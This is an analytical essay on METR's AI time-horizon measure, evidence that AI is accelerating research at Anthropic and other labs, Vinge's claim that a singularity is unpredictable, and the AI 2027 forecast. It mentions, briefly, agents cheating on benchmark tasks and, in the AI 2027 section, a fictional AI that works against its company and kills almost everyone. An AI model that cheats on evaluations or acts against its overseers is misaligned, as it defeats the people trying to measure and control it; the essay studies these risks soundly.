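METR expresses an AI system's ability as a length of time called its time horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because ordinary test scores didn't make clear what a system could do in practice.

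METR starts the calculation by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks and timing their attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates.

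An AI agent, which is a model connected to software tools, then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. The agent usually succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline, which has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, T is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as T increases. H is the time horizon, because when T equals H the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent. With H at two hours and b at 1, the agent completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent time horizon is therefore half an hour, and its 99 per cent horizon is 73 seconds. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons because it would need many very short tasks to measure them.

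Agents typically complete tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR once put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

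### From seven months to 3.6

METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The points lie near a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025 METR reported a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. It also found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

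In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It then recalculated the trend.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first revised figure uses the old measurements for the earliest models, which METR did not test again.)

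The doubling time gets shorter further down each column, as expected if progress has sped up. But it also gets shorter from left to right in the last two rows, even though the AI systems are largely the same. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, for example, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the revised set better overall.

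The revised tasks also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's update of 20 November used longer and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

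### A steeper exponential or a continuing acceleration

So far the horizons look more like an exponential that became steeper than a curve whose growth rate is still rising. November's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, well below the original seven months but longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. If doublings were still getting quicker, the November figure should have been lower. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed between the two estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, also describes some capabilities as continuing on an exponential path.

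The simplest hyperbola has already failed. Each doubling takes half the time left before the curve becomes infinite, so if the doubling that began in March 2025 took seven months, the time horizon should have become infinite in May 2026. The data can't rule out a hyperbola with a growth exponent closer to 1, which would become infinite later.

Another few months of data would also do little to show whether the time horizon is growing exponentially or hyperbolically. Suppose the horizon is now 27 hours and takes 3.6 months to double. Both an exponential and a hyperbola would then reach 54 hours in March 2027. After a further 1.8 months, the exponential would be at 76 hours and the hyperbola at 108, and the hyperbola would reach infinity 1.8 months after that. The gap between 76 and 108 hours is small compared with an uncertainty range as wide as 5 to 66 hours.

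Some of the earlier acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025. Models crossed this easier range between those two releases, which would have made progress look faster than it was. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the scale can't explain the growth from 1 hour to 27 hours.

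The human times are uncertain as well. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed attempts and rough estimates. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change only if the error grew with the length of the task, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

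### How a time horizon could become infinite

A time horizon can go to infinity without anything else becoming infinite. Ord distinguishes coordinate singularities, which are infinities that disappear in better coordinates, like the one at a black hole's event horizon, from essential singularities, which remain in any coordinates. (Physicists and mathematicians use "essential" differently.) He argues that some measures of AI could also have coordinate singularities, and that METR's time horizon is one such measure because it resembles an engineer's mean time between failures.

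Suppose an AI agent has a 10 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each stretch of work that would take a human an hour, and its developers reduce that chance by one percentage point every month.

| Month | Chance of completing an hour's work | 50 per cent time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 per cent | 6.6 hours |
| 5 | 95 per cent | 13.5 hours |
| 8 | 98 per cent | 34 hours |
| 9 | 99 per cent | 69 hours |
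| 9.9 | 99.9 per cent | 693 hours |
| 10 | 100 per cent | infinite |

At the start, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing each hour of work, which gives it about an even chance of completing 6.6 hours, so its time horizon is 6.6 hours. Over the next ten months, its chance of completing an hour's work rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent. The same improvement makes its time horizon follow a curve very close to the hyperbola 69/(10 − t), which has a vertical asymptote at month 10.

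In this example, if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the mistakes would roughly halve every 3.6 months. They would never reach zero, so the horizon would stay finite. The example is simpler than METR's data, in which success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, but the relation between reliability and horizon is similar.

Ord points out that a system with an infinite time horizon might still be less intelligent than a person. It would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, but it might be poor at learning from experience, learning from a few examples, or having original ideas. Another system might do much harder computer tasks with much less computing power. Ord also doubts that a longer horizon would shrink the generation time quickly, because the horizon measures how long a task an AI can handle, not how fast the AI works. A vertical time-horizon curve would therefore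 be weak evidence that intelligence was rising vertically.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's other report dealt more directly with feedback. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

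The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic adapted it from one kept by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate includes three unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier estimate, made without the newest models, was 1.7.

If each point on Epoch AI's index represents the same percentage improvement, gaining twice as many points a year means a steeper exponential. By one rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have recently gained 14 points a year. At that pace the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 28 points a year it would double every 2.1 months. The growth rate would keep rising only if the number of points gained each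 year kept rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and listed this as a reason its estimate might be too low.

METR's best guess, with wide uncertainty, was that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. If the effects of the causes are additive, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of twice. AI still helped mostly by assisting researchers, although METR saw signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

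Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed is different from a company's. If AI did half the work of a project 12 times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

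METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and the compute for training and experiments. It found none likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts only somewhat against the objection that a shortage of experiments would stop a software explosion, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its final view.

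Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

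METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticised Anthropic on the main point at issue, finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. These are reasons to take METR's judgement seriously, but readers still have to trust it on most of the evidence.

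The part of METR's evidence that Anthropic published allows a lower estimate. In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Rodriguez reports Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord calculated from the scores that progress was only 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. Both points seem right, so the public evidence alone doesn't seem to fully support METR's headline figure.

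### The other companies' records

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

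Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, was more positive a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

These statements may not conflict as much as they seem to. Because ideas get harder to find, a company could need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at a constant rate. AI could therefore be contributing a lot even when the index is steady, though a steady index does rule out a large acceleration in whatever it measures. Still, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the measured trend at Google DeepMind, which was steady.

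OpenAI's figure is between the other two. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's estimate that the frontier has advanced 16.4 index points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year covers the period since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17 per cent higher, far less than a doubling. Because the periods overlap, any true acceleration could be somewhat larger.

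Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which would make its acceleration look larger than the field's. METR accepted that Anthropic's early growth could have been unusually slow. Economists have drawn different conclusions from the public data. Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change at Anthropic. Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

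There is also public evidence of acceleration across the field, but only for certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them by trial and error. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without external tools, but that test had too few early results to detect a change reliably.

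### Naam's objection from real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He used records from inside OpenAI and Google, where researchers give AI agents ordinary tasks. At Google, the agents completed 80 per cent of tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. The figure for OpenAI was about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from the models' index scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

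Part of that gap exists because the people METR times have never seen the task before, like new employees. Someone who knows the project might finish up to ten times as fast. A tenfold correction would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. Even the full 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or a year and a half at the pace METR currently measures. The gap by itself therefore shows that AI performance on real work lags behind the benchmark, but not whether that performance is growing exponentially.

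Naam's argument about the growth rate is more important. He says that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November update of its September report, gives figures that can partly test this. Between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

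A curve like METR's can convert these percentages into time horizons. If the typical task lengths were three and six hours, the time horizons would be roughly as follows.

| Time horizon on OpenAI's own work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 per cent success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80 per cent success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The 80 per cent horizon hardly grew. The calculation is crude because each curve rests on only two points and the 80 per cent figures are extrapolated far beyond them. But it agrees with Naam's figure of 16 minutes, and it suggests that the disagreement arose because agents at OpenAI got much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. Anyone who needs to rely on an agent without checking its work would care more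 about the 80 per cent horizon.

Measured success also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run, but in only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed the tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If staff now delegate harder tasks, the records understate the agents' progress. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, but they are tidier than most real work.

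### Tasks that need judgement

METR's results support part of Naam's case. Its November update included work that no program can score. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but models remain weaker at them than at coding, where they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

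*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result at Epoch AI. Hong tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

These weaknesses matter for recursive self-improvement because research depends on choosing what to try. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one said an agent had suggested important ones. If people must keep choosing directions and judging results, they limit the speed of the whole loop, however quickly agents do the rest. One researcher thought he was still better than agents at picking ideas, but was not at all sure this would last.

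Tests with checkable answers can also make progress look smaller than it is. METR noted that even while AI was solving famous open problems, Anthropic's scores in mathematics had not risen much faster than before, perhaps because such tests, like MMLU, have a maximum score.

### The time between one model and the next

The measurements are good evidence that AI has been improving faster on checkable tasks since about 2024, and fairly good evidence that AI is now part of the reason. A steeper exponential would explain all of them. They don't rule out a vertical asymptote, but Ord showed that no finite record could.

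The generation time would be more informative than the slope, because growth in steps can have a vertical asymptote only if the steps keep getting shorter. There is a hint of it in METR's account of Anthropic, which finished training its three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The models were therefore probably only a month or two apart. This interval may not be the generation time, because Anthropic may have trained the models partly in parallel, and a finished model starts a new generation only if it helps to build the next one. Three models are also too few to show whether the interval is shrinking.

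## Vinge's claim that nothing past the singularity can be predicted

Vernor Vinge's best-known claim is that people will be unable to predict events once minds more intelligent than ours are driving them.

### The argument and its missing step

Vinge wrote in his 1983 column, as recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". In his 1993 essay, he supported this by comparing people with other animals. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out on real animals. People can test plans in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations even faster to differ from us as radically as we differ from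 other animals. He admitted that he could offer only an analogy, the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the first superhuman machine.

The argument has four steps:

1. If technology keeps improving, people will create minds much more intelligent than their own.
2. Those minds will then make the inventions and decisions that shape events.
3. Nobody can foresee the choices of a mind much more intelligent than their own.
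4. Therefore nobody can foresee events after that point.

Vinge stated the first two steps clearly but tended to go straight from them to the conclusion. In a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes, he said that because the creative impetus would not come from us, the result would be "in some sense unknowable". Yudkowsky supplied the third step in his Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay on the three schools. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that to know where Deep Blue will move, you have to play at its level.

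*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, comes close to proving this. If you could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves without a computer's help, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all its moves. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to predicting exact choices.

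Vinge varied the strength of the claim. In a 1990s interview, Wired's *Singular Visionary*, he called things past the singularity "completely unknowable", which is much stronger than "in some sense unknowable".

### The opaque wall

Vinge suspected that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the effects. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology could do. In the original symposium text of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that they had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to superhuman minds, and now even interplanetary empires did.

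In his 1983 column, Vinge wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In his own novels, he changed the laws of physics instead. In one region of his fictional galaxy, the Slow Zone, technology levels off after a few hundred years. According to the SF Encyclopedia, other writers avoid portraying superhuman minds directly.

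The wall is a real problem for novelists, but it is weak evidence about forecasting, because a novel needs far more detail than a forecast. A novelist has to decide what a superhuman character says and does in every scene, while a forecaster may only want to know whether people will still be alive or whether the world will use more electricity.

Vinge also predicted that, before the singularity, machines would take over higher and higher levels of work and ideas would spread faster. He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months.

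In 1998 Vinge suggested that the way software developed would show whether the singularity was coming. If engineers went on designing software step by step, it would probably become too complex for them to manage, and there would be no singularity. If the most powerful systems instead came from less predictable, more biological methods, and in ten or fifteen years were best described in animal terms, the singularity was probably coming. This was a good forecast, because neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain, took over AI research from about 2012.

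### Unpredictability without an asymptote

None of the four steps in Vinge's argument depends on speed. The argument would apply just as well if machine intelligence rose in a straight line for a century and stopped some way above the human level, provided the machines then made the important decisions. Vinge did expect the change to be very fast, but that was a separate opinion. In 1998 he agreed with his critics that nothing had to become infinite, and called the suggestion of infinity probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity".

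Damien Sullivan gave an extreme example in a discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Human beings could dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities that no novelist could portray, while an economist would notice only a modest rise in national output.

A vertical asymptote doesn't imply unpredictability either. When a rubber ball loses half its speed each time it hits the floor, each bounce lasts half as long as the one before. If the first bounce lasts one second, then in an idealised model infinitely many bounces are over within two seconds, and the number of bounces per second has a vertical asymptote at that moment. We can still easily predict that the ball will lie on the floor afterwards.

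### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky, who supplied the third step, also gave the best-known reason why the fourth doesn't follow from it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same next move for both men, whichever looked best to him. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, because his belief that Kasparov is the better player is about the final position rather than any of the moves.

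In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, and every turn might be different if the friend lived somewhere else, but he can predict before they set off that they will arrive. A reader added that when a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the room's temperature is easy to predict, but the times when the heating will switch on are not. In all these cases, something selects the actions because they lead to a particular result, so the result is easier to predict than the actions.

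If a 400-point lead in chess ratings means odds of about ten to one in the stronger player's favor, an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. As the gap grows, the weaker player becomes worse at guessing the opponent's moves and more certain of losing. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives that name to this mixture of ignorance and confidence, and rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than theirs.

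One weakness of the Kasparov example as a guide to superhuman AI is that Yudkowsky can predict the result only because he knows what Kasparov wants. If somebody had paid Kasparov to lose, the forecast would be wrong, and his skill would make a loss more certain. AI developers try to train particular goals into their systems, but can't yet reliably check which goals a system has ended up with.

Chess also has fixed rules that both players know. Outside chess, a more intelligent mind may find options that nobody knew were possible. A general in 1900 could have understood an enemy's aims perfectly and still not have prepared for an atomic bomb.

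### Goldfish, butterflies and the laws of physics

The most thorough test of Vinge's claim took place in 1998, when Robin Hanson invited more than thirty people to criticise it, including I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Many of those invited did not contribute. Hanson collected the comments and Vinge's replies and then, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, opened the debate to everyone on the Extropians mailing list for two weeks. Vinge was surprised that the critics mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, because in earlier conversations most people had doubted that machines could ever match humans.

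Vinge had said that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson answered that a creature can understand some things about a more intelligent one. Goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything. People have a general-purpose language and a science of minds, so they could probably grasp the outline of a better mind, if slowly. Groups can also understand things that no member understands alone. Hanson therefore expected prediction to get harder the further ahead people look, as it usually does, but not to become impossible past the singularity.

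Hal Finney, the cryptographer whose doubts about runaway knowledge Hanson had quoted, argued that even insects predict people fairly well. He pointed out that butterflies fly away from large animals, which protects them from people trying to catch them. Lice and cockroaches do well around people. An insect's instincts amount to a crude model of the world that is often right about the few things it covers. People might likewise predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that are simple enough for them to describe.

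This is reassuring only up to a point, because the insects that live among us are the ones whose instincts happened to work. The dodo had no fear of people because no earlier generation had needed it, and the species was extinct within about a century of meeting them. Instincts and models that suited the old world can fail badly when a new kind of mind arrives.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote a widely read book on superintelligence, relied on economics and values instead. He argued that if many superintelligences competed, ordinary economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. Those that wasted their resources would tend to lose them, however intelligent they were. He also expected people to influence the values of the first superintelligences, since people would build them. Someone who knew which values would prevail could predict roughly where the world was heading,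 though perhaps not what it would look like or how it would feel to live there. Bostrom even predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Each of these predictions depends on a condition. Economic pressure exists only if there are competitors, and Bostrom suspected there might be only one superintelligence. Knowing the builders' values helps predict what the machine will do only if they succeed in giving it those values, and he accepted that a mistake could give it values nobody had chosen.

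Physical laws are less conditional. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that relativity almost certainly rules out sending signals faster than light. If it does, nothing a machine launches from Earth can reach the nearest other star in less than about four years, however intelligent the machine is. Nielsen also cited the 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, which used only physics from the 1920s. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Mathematicians have also proved that certain problems take a conventional computer an impractically long time. Limits that experts believe in but have not proved are much less reliable.

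Nielsen also argued that being uncertain about the future does not mean knowing nothing about it. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the polls justified a high probability. A future would be wholly unpredictable only if no evidence favoured one outcome over another. Mitchell Porter made fun of this idea in the 1998 mailing list discussion, announcing that he had listed the possibilities and flipped a coin to find out what would happen at the singularity.

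### What Vinge conceded

Bostrom thought that complete unpredictability would also leave people with no reason to prepare, since no action today could be expected to make the future better. Yet in his 1993 essay, Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche that a small push can start, and urged people to set its initial conditions well, though he added that the right push might not be obvious. His advice makes sense only if some initial conditions have foreseeably better results than others.

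In his 1998 replies, Vinge also conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a milder view increasingly plausible. On this view, a superhuman mind might be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. The part that made decisions might be hardly deeper than a human mind, while the unconscious processes that fed it were far more complicated than ours.

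He then reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said that this did not restrict what the world afterwards would be like, and he enjoyed speculating about it. In the discussion, he ranked a very rapid takeoff in finely distributed computer networks first, and second a future with no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. He returned to the second possibility in a 2007 talk, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

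Hanson, exasperated, complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans. The complaint has some merit. "Less understandable" is much easier to defend than "completely unknowable", but it is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any future.

One participant, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the singularity was a horizon that moves away as people approach it. As their intelligence grew, they would see further, but there would always be something ahead that they could not understand. Vinge agreed that people who became superhuman might see it that way. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as that from a chimpanzee to a human, and was not sure that the people who came out of it would still be "us".

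### Szabo's comparison with markets and weather

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, was also on Hanson's list of invitees. In a later blog post, he asked what was so special about an unpredictable future. Nobody can predict the stock market or most features of the weather, he wrote, so by this definition both are never-ending singularities. Forecasters had also missed many large changes in ordinary life. Hardly anyone in the early 1950s expected the sexual revolution, and Szabo doubted that people twenty years before his post had imagined Facebook.

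A reader replied that people know a great deal about both markets and weather. Shares have tended to rise over the long run, and sharp swings are more common than they would be under a bell curve. Climate scientists disagree about future warming by only a few degrees. By contrast, it is unclear whether there will be any people after a singularity.

Szabo is right that ordinary life already contains plenty of surprises, so surprise alone can't mark a special date. But the reader's point is about whether forecasters can judge how wrong they are likely to be. They can do this for tomorrow's weather because they have watched many thousands of days. They have never watched a greater-than-human intelligence take over a civilisation, so they have no record of past errors to learn from.

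Others go further than Szabo and say that the event has already happened. The SF Encyclopedia mentions the view that earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted life with the internet and mobile phones. Sullivan argued in 1998 that companies and markets are already superhuman minds, since no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. But a company consists of people, who need wages and sleep and have familiar motives. Economists can use those facts to predict what the company will do, and they might not have such facts about a machine.

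### Means, ends, limits and timing

Vinge's argument is strongest when applied to the means a machine would use. If a machine is much better than people at inventing things, people can't list its inventions in advance, because anyone who could would be just as good an inventor. But people may still understand an invention once they see it. In 2026, for example, AI systems gave mathematicians proofs that nobody had foreseen but that people or computers could check.

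The argument is much weaker when applied to the results of superhuman choices, which could be quite predictable to anyone who knew the goals behind them. This makes studying AI systems' goals unusually valuable for forecasters. Some results might follow from almost any goal. For example, a machine whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to prove theorems could both use more computers and electricity. But predicting that a machine will acquire these resources leaves out most of what people care about, including whether it will have any use for people.

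Limits rule out some outcomes but don't determine which of the remaining ones will happen. For example, the speed of light prevents a new civilisation from reaching other stars for years, but it rules out almost nothing that the civilisation might do on Earth.

Predicting when advances will come is largely a separate problem from Vinge's. A forecaster has to estimate how much AI speeds up research and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and small errors in either estimate can shift the forecast by years. This is already difficult while people still do much of the research. Once machines do most of it, the date of each advance will depend partly on discoveries that people couldn't have made, so a forecaster who doesn't know how an advance will be made also won't know when.

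### AI 2027, a forecast through the steep part

Some forecasters have tried to predict what comes after the singularity anyway. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research.

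The authors wrote it one period at a time, starting with the first few months and asking what would probably happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trends in computing power and test scores, their own studies of questions such as what goals AI systems would have, and about 25 tabletop exercises in which players played governments and companies. More than 100 people commented on drafts.

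AI's effect on research drives the whole story.

| Date in the scenario | Most advanced system | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with people working without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

At the last of these speeds, the company makes about a year of progress every week.

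AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much better grounded through the end of 2026 than beyond that. Up to then, it could mostly extend existing trends. In its scenario, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI from 2027, so an early error in the forecast affects all the later predictions. It compares forecasting this period to predicting the course of a third world war, and considers it even further from any historical precedent.

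The story becomes less detailed just as progress is supposed to become fastest. Most of 2027 gets a chapter for each month, while 2029 gets one chapter in each ending. At the September 2027 speed, each of those 2029 chapters would cover about fifty years of progress at the old pace. The later chapters also focus more on what the machines achieve, such as new factories and international agreements, than on how they do it. This fits Yudkowsky's chess example, because it is easier to imagine that a superhuman system gets its way than to work out its moves.

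*AI 2027* has two endings. Its authors say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome, but their first story ended with a machine that pursued its own goals and killed almost everybody. They disliked that ending, so they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. The branches separate in October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 despite evidence that it is working against the company. In the first branch the company carries on, and in the second it slows down, builds systems whose reasoning people can follow, and keeps control of them.

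Capability follows the same curve in both stories until that decision, so even a perfect forecast of the curve would not have shown which story would happen. Having two branches does not imply that they are equally likely. The second was presented as a best guess at how people could muddle through, not as a recommended plan.

### How the early dates turned out

Only the early, gradual part of the scenario can be compared with events so far, and progress in 2025 was slower than predicted. *AI 2027* predicted that by the middle of that year AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. The best scores at the time were about 75 per cent. Early in 2026 the authors graded their predictions and concluded that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as forecast, though most of their predictions about the general course of events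 were on schedule. At that pace, the events predicted for September 2027 would happen around the start of 2029.

The year in the title was roughly the one the authors thought most likely, never their average forecast. Most of them thought the arrival would probably come later.

The gap seems to have narrowed during 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That speedup is between the scenario's figures for early 2026 and January 2027. The comparison is rough because METR looked at overall progress on well-specified tasks, while the scenario's figures count only better algorithms.

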